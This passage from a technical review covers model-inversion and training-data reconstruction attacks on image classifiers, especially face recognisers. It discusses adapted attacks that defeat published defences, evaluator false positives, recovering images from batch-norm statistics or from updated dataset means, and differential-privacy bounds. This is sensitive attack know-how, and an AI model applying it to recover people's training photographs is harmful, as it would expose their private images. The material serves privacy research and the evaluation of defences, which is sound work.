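Even the tuned start can mislead an attacker. Runkel and colleagues show five recovered images that all look like plausible photographs, but only four closely match training images. They conclude that this uncertainty protects some privacy, because an attacker without the training set can't tell which pictures are real. The protection is partial at best. An attacker who starts from known photographs can check whether the search has merely returned them, and a picture with a four-in-five chance of being real could still harm the person in it.

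An attacker could also try to test each candidate. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes a membership inference attack that uses the same stationarity equation but keeps the candidate images fixed and solves only for their weights λ_i. A high weight suggests that an image was in the training set. This evidence is useful for photographs that the attacker found elsewhere, but weaker for images that a search has already adjusted to fit the equation.

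*Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) describes an attack on classifiers built on large pretrained networks. The attack reconstructs the internal features that those networks compute. According to *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), it finds good reconstructions by clustering similar candidates, without using the original dataset.

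### Network inversion with little stated prior knowledge

In a separate line of work, Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, train a single generator against the target classifier without any public photographs. The loss rewards images that the classifier assigns to the requested class, and two further terms reward variety. Used alone, this loss produces varied images that the classifier labels confidently but that look nothing like the training data.

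To get images that resemble the training data, they add several terms to the loss. Three of these reflect how a classifier should behave on its training images:

- It should be highly confident about them.
- It should give the same label after small changes to the pixels.
- The gradient of its loss with respect to its weights should be small.

Two more loss terms reflect general properties of images. One penalises pixel values outside 0 to 1, and the other penalises squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The 2024 paper describes both terms as prior knowledge. The 2025 paper uses the same loss but describes the attack as using no "unobvious prior information" and no auxiliary data.

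The second claim is accurate, and the wording of the first allows for obvious priors. But the smoothness penalty is a substantial assumption, since it excludes most of the noisy images that a classifier accepts. The generator also builds each image by enlarging a small grid in stages, which favours smooth shapes even without a penalty. Neither paper removes the penalties one at a time, so the experiments can't separate the penalties' contribution from the classifier's.

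The 2025 paper compares three kinds of classifier by the average SSIM between each recovered image and the closest training image. Fully connected networks scored highest, from 0.65 on CIFAR-10 to 0.83 on MNIST. Convolutional networks scored from 0.58 to 0.73, and vision transformers from 0.62 to 0.78. Suhail and Sethi conclude that convolutional networks reveal the least, though on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the transformer scored 0.68 and the convolutional network 0.69.

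These scores do not show that the networks memorised particular images, because in a large set of handwritten digits almost any well-formed 7 will closely resemble some training example. The paper gives no score for new images of the same classes or for the class means, either of which would show how much similarity to expect without memorisation. The 2024 paper found that quality fell as the training set grew from 1,000 images to 60,000. This suggests that the recovered pictures depend somewhat on the particular training images, but they could still be class representatives.

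## Thirteen models retested with adapted attacks

An attack can fail to recover a face because the model holds little information about the person or because the search went wrong. Developers of defences against inversion tend to assume the first explanation. They train a model with a protective method, run a published attack on it with the published settings, and report how far attack accuracy drops. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues retested thirteen kinds of model after making two small changes to the attack, and attack accuracy on FaceScrub rose for twelve of them.

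### Failed attacks on a model that memorised its data

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, describes a failed Plug & Play attack on a model that had certainly stored its training data. They shuffled the labels of the FaceScrub photographs and trained a ResNet-152 until it gave the assigned label for 99.6% of them. Shuffled labels follow no pattern, so the network could only have memorised them. To evaluate the attack, the researchers used the features of a separate network, FaceNet, to measure the distance between each recovered face and the nearest training photograph with the same label. The distance was 1.249, compared with 0.768 for an ordinary network.

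This is not surprising, because a shuffled class contains many different people and has no typical face. But the network still holds information about every photograph, which membership inference might reveal, so a model that resists inversion can still fail other privacy tests.

In another experiment, the researchers deleted 97.8% of the pixels in each photograph before training. Attack accuracy was still 59.2%, compared with 63.4% for a network of similar test accuracy trained on whole photographs. The deleted pixels can't have come from the network, so the generator must have filled them in. Some theorems guarantee privacy for such pixels, but only against unbiased estimates. They don't cover an attacker whose generator draws only faces, because that attacker's estimates are strongly biased.

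Two results count against the usual explanation of why defences work, that they make the network's internal features depend less on the training images. Most of the successful defences barely changed the standard measure of this dependence. When the researchers retuned one defence, BiDO, so that the measure fell sharply in most of the network, attack accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.5%.

### How the defences work

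Eight of the thirteen conditions are practical defences:

- MID penalises an estimate of how much the network's internal features reveal about the input.
- BiDO weakens the statistical dependence between images and internal features, and strengthens the dependence between those features and the labels.
- TL-DMI leaves the early layers as they were after training on public images, and trains only the later layers on the private ones.
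- NegLS, or negative label smoothing, sets the training target slightly above 1 for the right class and slightly below 0 for the others, which makes the network overconfident.
- RoLSS removes a late skip connection, a shortcut that carries signals past several layers, so that useful gradients reach the image less easily.
- RoLSS-SSF weakens the same shortcut without removing it.
- Trap-MID trains the network to give a certain label to any image that contains a hidden trigger pattern, so that the attack finds the trigger and not the face.
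- MIDRE erases random patches of the training photographs.

A ninth method, AT-AT, reverses adversarial training. The software finds a tiny change to a photograph that makes the network misidentify the person, then trains the network to assign that wrong identity to the altered photograph. The network comes to rely on patterns that people can't see and becomes extremely easy to fool. The researchers designed AT-AT to test a theory about why inversion works.

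The remaining conditions are an undefended network, two strengths of adversarial training, and MixUp, which trains on blends of two photographs with their labels blended in the same proportions.

### A different loss and a larger step

Smith and colleagues used two network designs and two sets of faces, which makes 52 trained models. They attacked 100 people per model with Plug & Play and kept the generator and the target models fixed. In place of the Poincaré loss, they minimised

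L = −Σ_j q_j log P_j, with q_c = 1 − α + α/C and q_j = α/C for every other class

where c is the target person and C is the number of classes. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary loss, −log P_c. Setting α = −0.05 turns the NegLS defence into an attack.

The upward push on the target's score is q_c − P_c. When P_c reaches 0.999, the push is 0.001 with the ordinary loss but about 0.051 with the negative setting, so the search still has a direction to follow after the classifier becomes confident. The researchers also raised the initial step size from 0.005 to 0.05. A larger step can carry the search past a small peak where it would otherwise get stuck.

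The table gives attack accuracy for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. "Best" is the highest accuracy among the standard attack and the two adapted ones. The last two columns give accuracy as measured by a second evaluation classifier, which was adversarially trained.

| Target model | Standard attack | Best | Standard attack, second evaluator | Best, second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% | 76.4% |
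| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 21.9% | 36.4% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 49.4% | 65.7% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% | 33.8% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% | 47.6% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% | 47.0% | 58.1% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3% | 49.2% | 35.0% | 46.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% | 65.5% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 34.3% | 55.2% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| MixUp | 48.8% | 90.6% | 33.1% | 71.9% |
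| Adversarial training, weaker | 67.6% | 84.2% | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% | 96.0% |

The model with Trap-MID did worse under an adapted attack than the undefended model under the standard attack. Attack accuracy against NegLS, which had looked like one of the strongest defences, rose more than sixfold.

Choosing the best of three results overstates what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker doesn't have the evaluation classifier and can't tell which attack worked best. This matters little here because the negatively smoothed attack alone beat the standard attack in 25 of the 26 comparisons on ResNet-152 across both sets of faces. The ordinary loss with the larger step was less reliable, and lowered accuracy on BiDO from 75.4% to 57.5%.

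The experiment changed the loss and the step size together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The combination may matter. According to Smith and colleagues, the developers of NegLS missed the weakness because they had tried other losses and larger steps, but never the ordinary loss with a larger step.

The gains also depend on the data and the attack. On CelebA, accuracy against NegLS on ResNet-152 rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. With the newer IF-GMI attack, the same changes mostly lowered accuracy, although against NegLS it rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. Unmodified IF-GMI reached 77.4% against MIDRE, more than any version of Plug & Play. No attack was strongest against every defence, so a developer who tests only one will often overestimate the protection. AT-AT withstood all of these attacks, but the changes were generic, and nobody has published an attack designed for it.

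### Counting the same faces differently

Attack accuracy also depends on the evaluation classifier, which is usually a conventionally trained Inception network. Smith and colleagues scored the same images with an adversarially trained Inception network, which was nearly as accurate on real FaceScrub photographs (93.3%, compared with 96.9% for the conventional one).

Rescoring the same images with a different evaluator raised the score from 43.0% to 90.1% for the more strongly adversarially trained target and lowered it from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended one. The researchers don't treat either evaluator as ground truth, but they conclude that the usual one understates leakage from models that rely on visible features. Another possibility is that an evaluator gives higher scores to images made with a network trained like itself.

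FaceNet distance is a third measure of leakage. With the best attack for each model, the distance was 0.712 for the undefended network, 0.758 for weaker adversarial training and 0.829 for stronger. The undefended network, with the smallest distance, leaked most by this measure and by the usual evaluator, but both adversarially trained networks leaked more than it did by the second evaluator. Mejia and colleagues got clearer pictures from an adversarially trained network, which is consistent with the second evaluator's results, but whether adversarial training makes this kind of attack more successful depends on the measure used.

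An evaluator can also accept a face that looks nothing like the target. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, collected faces that Plug & Play had recovered from a FaceScrub classifier but that did not show the right person. The usual Inception evaluator accepted 89.04% of them. As a control, they assigned random FaceScrub names to photographs of random strangers, and the evaluator accepted 0.94%. They attribute the gap to adversarial patterns that transfer from the target network to an evaluator trained on the same people for the same task.

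False acceptances by the evaluator can greatly inflate the reported attack accuracy. If 70 of 100 recovered faces show the target, and the evaluator accepts all 70 plus 89% of the other 30, the reported accuracy is about 97% rather than 70%.

The control probably exaggerates the role of adversarial patterns, because a failed reconstruction may still share a jawline or hairstyle with the target, while a random stranger usually won't. Strangers chosen for their resemblance to the target would be a fairer comparison. Still, Ho and colleagues found high false-positive rates across 27 attack set-ups when they replaced the evaluator with a multimodal language model, which can compare images without having trained on the private classes.

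The adapted attacks could therefore also produce more false positives, since they optimize the score more strongly. The other measures suggest that most of the gain is real. For NegLS, the second evaluator's score rose from 6.9% to 47.6%, and the FaceNet distance fell from 1.217, close to the value for shuffled labels, to 0.796. But all these measures rely on neural networks, and Smith and colleagues report no test with human participants like the one in the 2015 face-recognition study.

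### Predicting leakage from robustness

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* proposes that models leak when they rely on robust features, which are visible to people and survive small changes to the image. A model that relies on faint but predictive patterns would give the attacker little to draw. To test this, the researchers fitted a regression to 18 models, some undefended and the rest protected by MID, BiDO or TL-DMI:

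log(m/(1 − m)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂R(0.0025) + β₃R(0.0005) + β₄R(0.00001)

Here m is the expected attack accuracy and A is test accuracy. R(ε) is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly when an adversary may change each pixel value by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. All three values of ε are smaller than one brightness step (1/255, or 0.0039). At the usual ε of 0.031, the models classified almost no images correctly and were indistinguishable.

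The fit had a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers expected it to fail for defences that obstruct the attacker's gradients, and at first it did. When Smith and colleagues applied the published coefficients to 32 models with other defences or training methods, the pseudo-R² was 0.317. They then fitted new coefficients to 16 models with the original four conditions and tested those coefficients on the same 32 models.

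| Coefficients | Attack | Evaluator | Pseudo-R² on the 32 models | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Standard | Usual | 0.317 | 34.3 |
| New | Standard | Usual | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| New | Best of three | Usual | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| New | Standard | Second | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| New | Best of three | Second | 0.740 | 15.6 |

The main result is the rise from 0.317 to 0.740. About two thirds of it came from fitting new coefficients, and the rest came from better attacks and the second evaluator.

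The regression coefficients are unstable. With the same attack and evaluator, the coefficient for R(0.00001) changed from 4.39 in the original regression to −1.22 in the new one, and the coefficient for test accuracy changed from −0.19 to 6.42. The predictors are correlated, so a small set of models isn't enough to determine which of them matters. Estimates of the trade-off between leakage and robustness are therefore unreliable, including the earlier paper's figure of 0.31 points of robustness lost per point of reduced leakage at ε = 0.0025.

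The 0.740 also depends heavily on the eight adversarially trained models, which are far more robust than all the others. Recalculating the fit from the published coefficients and measurements gives 0.740 for all 32 models but only about 0.5 without those eight. Among the remaining 24, test accuracy alone gives a better fit, with a squared correlation of about 0.7 on the same log-odds scale, partly because some RoLSS models were so inaccurate that they had little to leak.

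Two of the FaceScrub models show that robustness and attack success are only loosely related. TL-DMI and Trap-MID have almost the same robustness, with none at the two larger allowances and about 84% and 86%, respectively, at the smallest. Yet the best attack reached 45.9% on TL-DMI and 87.3% on Trap-MID.

Robustness can be measured without running an inversion attack, so a correlation across models can justify using it as a warning sign. The correlation can't show that lowering a particular model's robustness would protect anyone. The 52 models also come from only thirteen training methods and share the same photographs, so they provide less independent evidence than 52 unrelated models would.

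The better evidence about cause comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained ten networks and chose five at random to receive AT-AT. Attack accuracy was 84% without AT-AT and 6.5% with it. This shows that AT-AT causes the attack to fail, though the training may have changed more than robustness. Strengthening AT-AT made little difference in a separate comparison, where attack accuracy was 9.9% at the weakest setting and 7.1% at a setting fifteen times as strong.

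Gradient alignment, the explanation favoured by Peng and colleagues, predicted leakage much less well than robustness did. Smith and colleagues got a pseudo-R² of 0.085 on the held-out models when they used alignment instead. Trap-MID had one of the lowest alignment scores under the standard attack but still leaked heavily under the adapted ones.

### False certainty

Some defences work at least partly by misleading the search. *Confidently Wrong*, from November 2026, measures how confident face classifiers are about people they never trained on. Average confidence on strangers was 0.42 for an ordinary network, 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with MIDRE and 0.90 with NegLS. The researchers trained eight versions of each defence, and those more confident about strangers resisted inversion better, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

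The generator's first faces are of people the classifier was not trained on. If the classifier already assigns one of them to the target with near-total confidence, the search has almost nothing left to improve and stops far from the right face. To test this, the researchers reversed their sharpening experiment by dividing a defended model's scores by a constant to lower its confidence. As its confidence on people outside its training data fell from 0.90 to 0.37, attack accuracy rose from 29% (reported as 24% elsewhere in the paper) to 84%.

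A white-box attacker can divide the scores too, so this protection works only until an attacker thinks to do that. It also harms other people, because a face-recognition system that assigns very high confidence to strangers' faces will match them to names on a watchlist.

Overconfidence doesn't fully explain BiDO's resistance to the attack. A version trained to be less confident about strangers, with a confidence of 0.22, resisted almost as well as the original (52.4% against 49.4%).

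The paper recommends MixUp as a defence without this side effect. MixUp cut Plug & Play's accuracy on FaceScrub from 85.9% to 10.9% and lost far less robustness than AT-AT, which would be a serious exception to the proposed tradeoff. But the test used the standard attack, and the paper reports weak gradients during the search. Adapted attacks overcame this kind of obstacle when they raised accuracy on another MixUp model from 48.8% to 90.6%. The November study mostly blended photographs in fairly even proportions, while the October study mostly used blends dominated by one photograph. Stronger blending may protect better, but the 10.9% is weak evidence of privacy until someone runs an adapted attack on it.

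### Models without a usable gradient

Quantisation stores a network's weights and internal values with fewer bits so it runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which stops backpropagation. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* describes a white-box attack on two 8-bit palmprint classifiers, one of which returned a gradient of exactly zero and the other no gradient.

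Quantising a palmprint model to 4 bits made inversion harder but did not prevent it. A black-box attack that needed only the reported probabilities succeeded for 54% of people on the full-precision model and 26% on the 4-bit version. An attack counted as successful only if both the target model and a separate evaluator recognised the person. The quantisation method was designed to resist inversion, and it reduced the model's accuracy from 99.01% to 96.55%. An attacker who has the stored integers and their scale factors could probably also rebuild an approximate network without the rounding and compute gradients through it.

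### Certified robustness and a different leak

If robust models leak more, a proposal to protect privacy through robustness looks like a contradiction. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, made one in January. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of each query and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If the top label has probability p_A under the noise and the next has p_B, the answer stays the same for every input within a distance of

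R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In practice the software estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee can fail with a small probability α. Someone who sees only the label can then tell the query from any chosen neighbour within R with an advantage of at most α/2 over guessing.

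This protects the person whose data go into a query, such as a patient whose age an observer tries to infer from a health recommendation. It does not cover the people in the training set, so it does not address the leak in the robustness regression, where the attacker has the model's parameters and tries to recover the faces it was trained on.

Jin and colleagues combined the two subjects in one experiment. They ran an inversion attack that uses only the classifier's predicted labels and is guided by whether small changes to an image change its label. Smoothing cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 4% at the highest noise level. At half that noise, the success rate was 21% and the classifier kept 98.4% accuracy. Differentially private training reduced the success rate to 17%, but only when accuracy fell to 61.7%. Its ε was above three million, too high for a meaningful formal guarantee,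 so the comparison provides little evidence about differential privacy.

The formal guarantee doesn't cover this result either. The system returned the most common label without checking whether the certificate held, and the certified distance R is small. With σ = 0.05, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.064. Spread evenly over a 64 by 64 colour image, that is a change of about 0.0006 per pixel value, less than a sixth of one brightness step. An attacker could try larger changes, and the study reports no attack adapted to the smoothing.

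Smoothing also doesn't change the network's weights, so an attacker who obtains them can skip the noise or use it to improve the attack. Peng and colleagues raised Plug & Play's accuracy by averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image. Averaging can therefore sharpen useful signals for an attacker who has the weights, even though it hides them from one who sees only labels.

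## What the need for a prior means for privacy

Nearly every successful attack described so far needed some prior. Whether this need protects the people in the training data depends on how hard the prior is to get and how much an attacker could have guessed without the model. Both can be calculated for the dataset mean because it is so simple.

### Where an attacker gets the mean

A classifier works properly only on inputs scaled like its training images, so whoever releases a model normally publishes the scaling constants too. For many image classifiers, these include an average for each colour. The averages usually supplied with ImageNet models are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who uses them as a starting point gets a uniform, slightly warm grey image, much like the grey image that Mejia and colleagues start from. If a network subtracts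 a full mean image instead, its publisher reveals more, because users need that image to run the network correctly.

An attacker can also estimate the dataset mean from public images in the same domain. If a pixel's values have a standard deviation of s, the average of m public images differs from the true mean by about s/√m. With s = 64 grey levels and 1,000 images, the error is about 2 grey levels. This assumes that the public images have the same framing and lighting as the private ones. The method gives only the mean of the whole dataset, because the attacker can't estimate a private person's class mean from photographs of other people.

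The model itself may contain the averages. Many networks have batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of a layer's output using the average and variance of the current batch of training images. A network in use may receive only one image at a time, so these layers also keep running averages of both statistics from training, and anyone with the model's parameters has these too.

The weights of a linear classifier don't reveal the dataset mean, but batch normalisation can. If a batch-normalisation layer follows a first layer that computes Wx + b, its stored average is roughly Wμ + b, where μ is the dataset mean. With 1,000 units and 784 pixels, the attacker has 1,000 equations for the 784 values of μ and can usually solve for an approximate mean image. A convolutional first layer applies the same filters at every position, so its stored averages reveal little more than the average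 of each colour.

### The DeepInversion penalty

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used the averages from every batch-normalisation layer, not just the first. Their method, DeepInversion, optimises a batch of images x for chosen classes by minimising

L(x) + R_prior(x) + α Σ_l ( |μ_l(x) − m_l| + |v_l(x) − s_l| )

Here L is the classification loss, and R_prior penalises total variation and large pixel values. For layer l, μ_l(x) and v_l(x) are the channel averages and variances that the synthetic batch produces, and m_l and s_l are the stored averages and variances. α sets the strength of the penalty. If a layer had a single channel with a stored average of 0.4 and variance of 0.09, a batch with an average of 1.0 and variance of 0.25 would add 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76 to the sum.

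The CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 256 images and ran for 2,000 steps, starting from Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the network takes inputs normalised in the usual way, 0 is the average colour of the training set and 1 is its typical contrast, so even this random start contains two statistics of the data.

Yin and colleagues measured how useful the images were by using them to train a new network, the student, to imitate the original one. The table gives the student's accuracy on real photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

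| Terms in the search | VGG-11 to VGG-11 | VGG-11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
| Plus R_prior | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
| Plus stored averages and variances | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |
| Plus a reward for images on which student and original disagree | 90.78% | 90.36% | 93.26% |
| Original network, for comparison | 92.34% | 92.34% | 95.42% |

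The stored statistics added between 44 and 61 percentage points, far more than the smoothness penalties did. Yin and colleagues describe the method as using no additional information about the training dataset. The attacker supplies no images, but the stored statistics were computed from the training images. Part of the prior therefore comes with the model, and an assessment of what the model leaks should count it. A generator trained on public faces need not be counted, because the attacker would have it even without the model.

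The experiment doesn't show that DeepInversion exposes individuals, because student accuracy measures whether the generated images are useful for training, and each stored average covers many training images. An owner can also merge a batch-normalisation layer into the weights before it, a common way to speed up a finished network, so that the averages no longer appear separately.

An attacker who doesn't know what kind of images a model classifies can't choose a suitable public dataset. *Rethinking Model Inversion Attacks With Patch-Wise Reconstruction* (Jang, Lyu and Yang, 2023) lists domain inference, which tries to find this out, as a separate type of attack. One way to do it is to run public faces, X-rays and street scenes through the network and see which set produces channel averages closest to the stored ones. With black-box access, the attacker could look for the set that gets the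 most confident labels, but this would be unreliable against a model that is overconfident about everything. The class names often reveal the domain anyway.

### What the mean gives away

Replacing one of n images changes any pixel of their average by at most 255/n grey levels. This limit is 17 levels for the 15 photographs that Nguyen and colleagues averaged, a change that is easy to see. It is about half a level for the 500 training images in the attack by Haim and colleagues, and about 0.005 levels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

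Small shifts in many pixels can together be evidence that a photograph is in a published average. An attacker who has the photograph can test this by subtracting the population mean from both the photograph and the average, multiplying the results pixel by pixel and adding up the products. For an average of n images, each with d independent pixel values of equal variance, the total is about √(d/n) standard deviations higher if the photograph is included than if it is not. With d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, this difference is about 14 standard deviations for 15 images, 2.5 for 500 and 0.25 for 50,000. The test is weaker on real photographs because neighbouring pixels are correlated.

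An attacker who knows the exact mean and every other image can recover the missing image by subtraction:

x_n = nμ − (x_1 + … + x_{n−1})

This works for any n if the published mean is precise enough. If the owner rounds it to whole grey levels, the error of up to 0.5 grows to 7.5 levels for 15 images, which leaves a recognisable picture, and to 250 levels for 500 images, which is too large for single pixels to be useful. But software usually stores such averages as 32-bit numbers. For values below 256, correct rounding to this format causes an error of at most 0.0000076, which grows to about 0.4 for 50,000 images. Because this is less than 0.5 and the original pixel values are whole numbers, the attacker can recover all of them exactly by rounding the result.

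Few attackers have all the other images, but an attacker can also recover an image from two versions of the mean. If an owner publishes the mean of n images, then adds one image and publishes the new mean, the added image is (n + 1)μ_new − nμ_old. For example, if a pixel averages 100 over three images and 110 over four, its value in the fourth image is 440 − 300 = 140. Deleting someone's photograph and publishing an updated mean would expose the photograph in the same way.

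Adding noise to the mean prevents exact subtraction. For 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 size, Gaussian noise of about 1.4 grey levels per pixel is enough for differential privacy with ε = 1 and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. For 500 images, the same guarantee requires noise of 137 levels, which would obscure the average image. An owner can therefore protect the average of a large dataset while barely changing it, but cannot do the same for a small class.

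### An attacker who knows every other record

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) deliberately assumes an attacker who has the model's parameters, the training algorithm and every training record except one. Hardly any real attacker knows this much, but a defence that works against this one also works against weaker ones. The definition of differential privacy implicitly assumes the same attacker.

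Recovering a missing record from a mean by subtraction is the simplest case of their first attack. The mean is the value of θ that minimises Σ_i |x_i − θ|², and at the minimum the terms' gradients add up to zero. The gradients also add up to zero for any model trained to the exact minimum of a smooth convex loss. The attacker adds up the gradients of the known records, and the missing record's gradient must be the negative of that sum.

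For logistic regression with a constant term and no penalty on the weights, let r_i be the predicted probability minus the true label, 0 or 1, for record i. At the minimum, Σ_i r_i = 0 and Σ_i r_i x_i = 0, so the missing record is

x = Σ_known r_i x_i / Σ_known r_i

Suppose two known records have values 10 and 20, and r is 0.3 for the first and −0.1 for the second. The missing value is then (3 − 2)/0.2 = 5. The attacker needs no prior about the missing record, and the attack works whether or not the model overfits. The same result applies to the warfarin model, which was a linear regression. Someone who had every other patient's record, and the coefficients to enough decimal places, could recover the last patient's record.

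Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to do the reconstruction:

1. Take thousands of other images, and for each one train a separate classifier on the known records plus that image.
2. Train the second network to predict the added image from the classifier's weights.
3. Give it the weights of the real model, and take its output as the missing image.

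On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered clear pictures of individual training images. Increasing the number of known records from 5,000 to 50,000 didn't weaken it. But the attack failed when the attacker didn't know the random weights from which training started. On MNIST, it failed without them even after the researchers trained 5 million classifiers for step 1.

### Counting only what the model adds

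How good a reconstruction is depends on what it is compared with. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, compare it with the best guess an attacker could make before seeing the model. If the attacker always guesses the same image a, the average squared error is

E|x − a|² = E|x − μ|² + |μ − a|²

The second term is zero when the guess a equals the mean μ, so the mean is the best guess. The reconstruction ratio is the attack's typical error divided by the typical error of this guess. A ratio of 1 means the attack did no better than guessing the mean, and a ratio of 0 means perfect recovery.

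The table applies this ratio to the CIFAR-10 results of Balle and colleagues. It uses 64 grey levels, the standard deviation of CIFAR-10 pixels, as the typical error of guessing the mean.

| Guess at the missing image | Typical error, grey levels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Another photograph chosen at random | 90 | 1.41 |
| The dataset mean | 64 | 1.00 |
| The most similar image the attacker already has | 44 | 0.68 |
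| Attack with known starting weights | 18 | 0.28 |
| Attack with unknown starting weights | 78 | 1.22 |

The third row is a threshold rather than an attack, because picking the most similar image requires seeing the target. Balle and colleagues count a reconstruction as successful if it is closer to the target than that image is, which is a stricter test than beating the mean. The mean, a blurred average of the whole dataset, is closer to the target than the reconstruction in the last row, although that attack would seem to have learned something if it were compared only with random photographs.

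Ignoring the prior can also make a formal guarantee meaningless. Bourne and Allison discuss a 2022 bound by Guo and colleagues on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, in which a squared error of 1 per pixel marks "perfect privacy". But an attacker who has never seen the model can guess 0.5 for every pixel, and the squared error will never exceed 0.25 per pixel, well below that threshold.

The pixel mean is the right baseline only for pixel error. An average face has a low pixel error but doesn't identify anyone, so a test of identity or of a single attribute needs its own baseline, such as the generator-only results of Jia and colleagues. Bourne and Allison allow for this by letting the analyst choose which features to compare, such as a region of the image or a perceptual measure.

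A convincing picture can also contain nothing from the target record. When Balle and colleagues attacked digit classifiers trained with strong differential privacy, their second network still produced realistic digits, but the wrong ones.

### Bounds that start from the prior

Differential privacy limits how far an attacker can improve on the prior. Let κ be the chance that the best guess succeeds without the model. Balle and colleagues prove that if training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε and no failure probability, no attack succeeds with probability above κe^ε. An attacker trying to recover a four-digit number from a licence plate in a training photograph starts with a chance of 1 in 10,000. With ε = 4, the bound is about 55 in 10,000. If the attacker has narrowed the options to ten, the bound is 5.5, which exceeds 1 and therefore sets no limit.

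Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, derived a tighter limit for the usual way of training networks with differential privacy. DP-SGD limits the length of each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum at every step. If every step uses all the records, the limit on the attacker's success is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ )

where T is the number of steps, σ is the noise relative to the gradient limit, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At ε = 4 with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, √T/σ is about 0.9. The chance of picking the right one of ten candidates can then rise from 10% to at most about 35%. For the licence plate, it can rise from 0.01% to about 0.24%.

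The two examples rank differently depending on whether we measure the attacker's improvement as a difference or a ratio. With ten candidates, he gains 25 percentage points, but his chance becomes only 3.5 times as high. With the licence plate, he gains less than a quarter of a percentage point, but his chance becomes 24 times as high. The difference better measures how many people an attack would expose, while the ratio is closer to what differential privacy limits. A report of leakage should therefore give the prior chance as well as the improvement.

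Hayes and colleagues also ran an attack that checks each of ten candidates against the gradients released during training. With ε fixed at 4 and 1% of the records used at each step, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time, and the limit on its success was 20%. With 99% of the records, the figures were 32% and 35%. The limit is therefore nearly tight, but ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction.

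Bourne and Allison later dropped the list of candidates. They measure how many bits of information training reveals about one record, and compare this with how uncertain the record was to begin with. In the simplest case, a record consists of m independent Gaussian values with equal variance. If training reveals at most I bits, the reconstruction ratio is at least 2^(−I/m). For m = 100, the ratio is at least 0.93 if training reveals at most 10 bits, and at least 0.5 if it reveals at most 100. For DP-SGD, they calculate a limit on I from the noise and the sampling rate before training begins. They estimate the uncertainty of real images from a sample.

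On CelebA with ε = 16, which common guidelines class as weak, the ratio for pixels is at least 0.51. The classifier's accuracy was 96.1%, about one point lower than with ordinary training. At ε = 8, this minimum was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four datasets tested. The theorem covers any attack, including biased ones that rely on a strong prior, whereas earlier theorems covered only unbiased estimates.

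These minimums are averages over the population, so an attacker could recover some people's images far more accurately than the average. They also assume that the training records are independent. Bourne and Allison warn that preprocessing computed across the whole training set breaks this assumption. Subtracting the private dataset mean from every image is preprocessing of this kind. An owner who wants the guarantee could use constants from public images instead.

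### Differential privacy and the class representative

All these limits concern a single record, but inversion usually recovers a class representative. If the class is "truck" and the training set has thousands of photographs of different trucks, differential privacy leaves the representative almost unchanged. It hides whether any one photograph was in the training set, but the attacker can still learn what trucks look like. This is how differential privacy should work, since removing any one photograph would not change what the attacker learns.

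A face recogniser is harder to protect because a model that reliably recognises Alice cannot have a strong differential privacy guarantee that covers her. Such a guarantee treats all her photographs as one record and requires the model to behave almost the same whether or not they are in the data. Suppose the model distinguishes 40 people and recognises a new photograph of Alice 95% of the time, while a model trained without her would pick her label 1 time in 40. If the guarantee allows no failure probability, ε must be at least ln(0.95/0.025), or about 3.6. With 1,000 people, the minimum is about 6.9.

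Differential privacy therefore protects well against reconstruction of one training photograph, even at values of ε too large to rule out membership inference. It gives little protection against an attacker who wants a likeness of a person the model has to recognise. Such a likeness is closer to an average than to a photograph, and the dispute described earlier is about whether it invades the person's privacy.

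### Whether ignorance protects anyone

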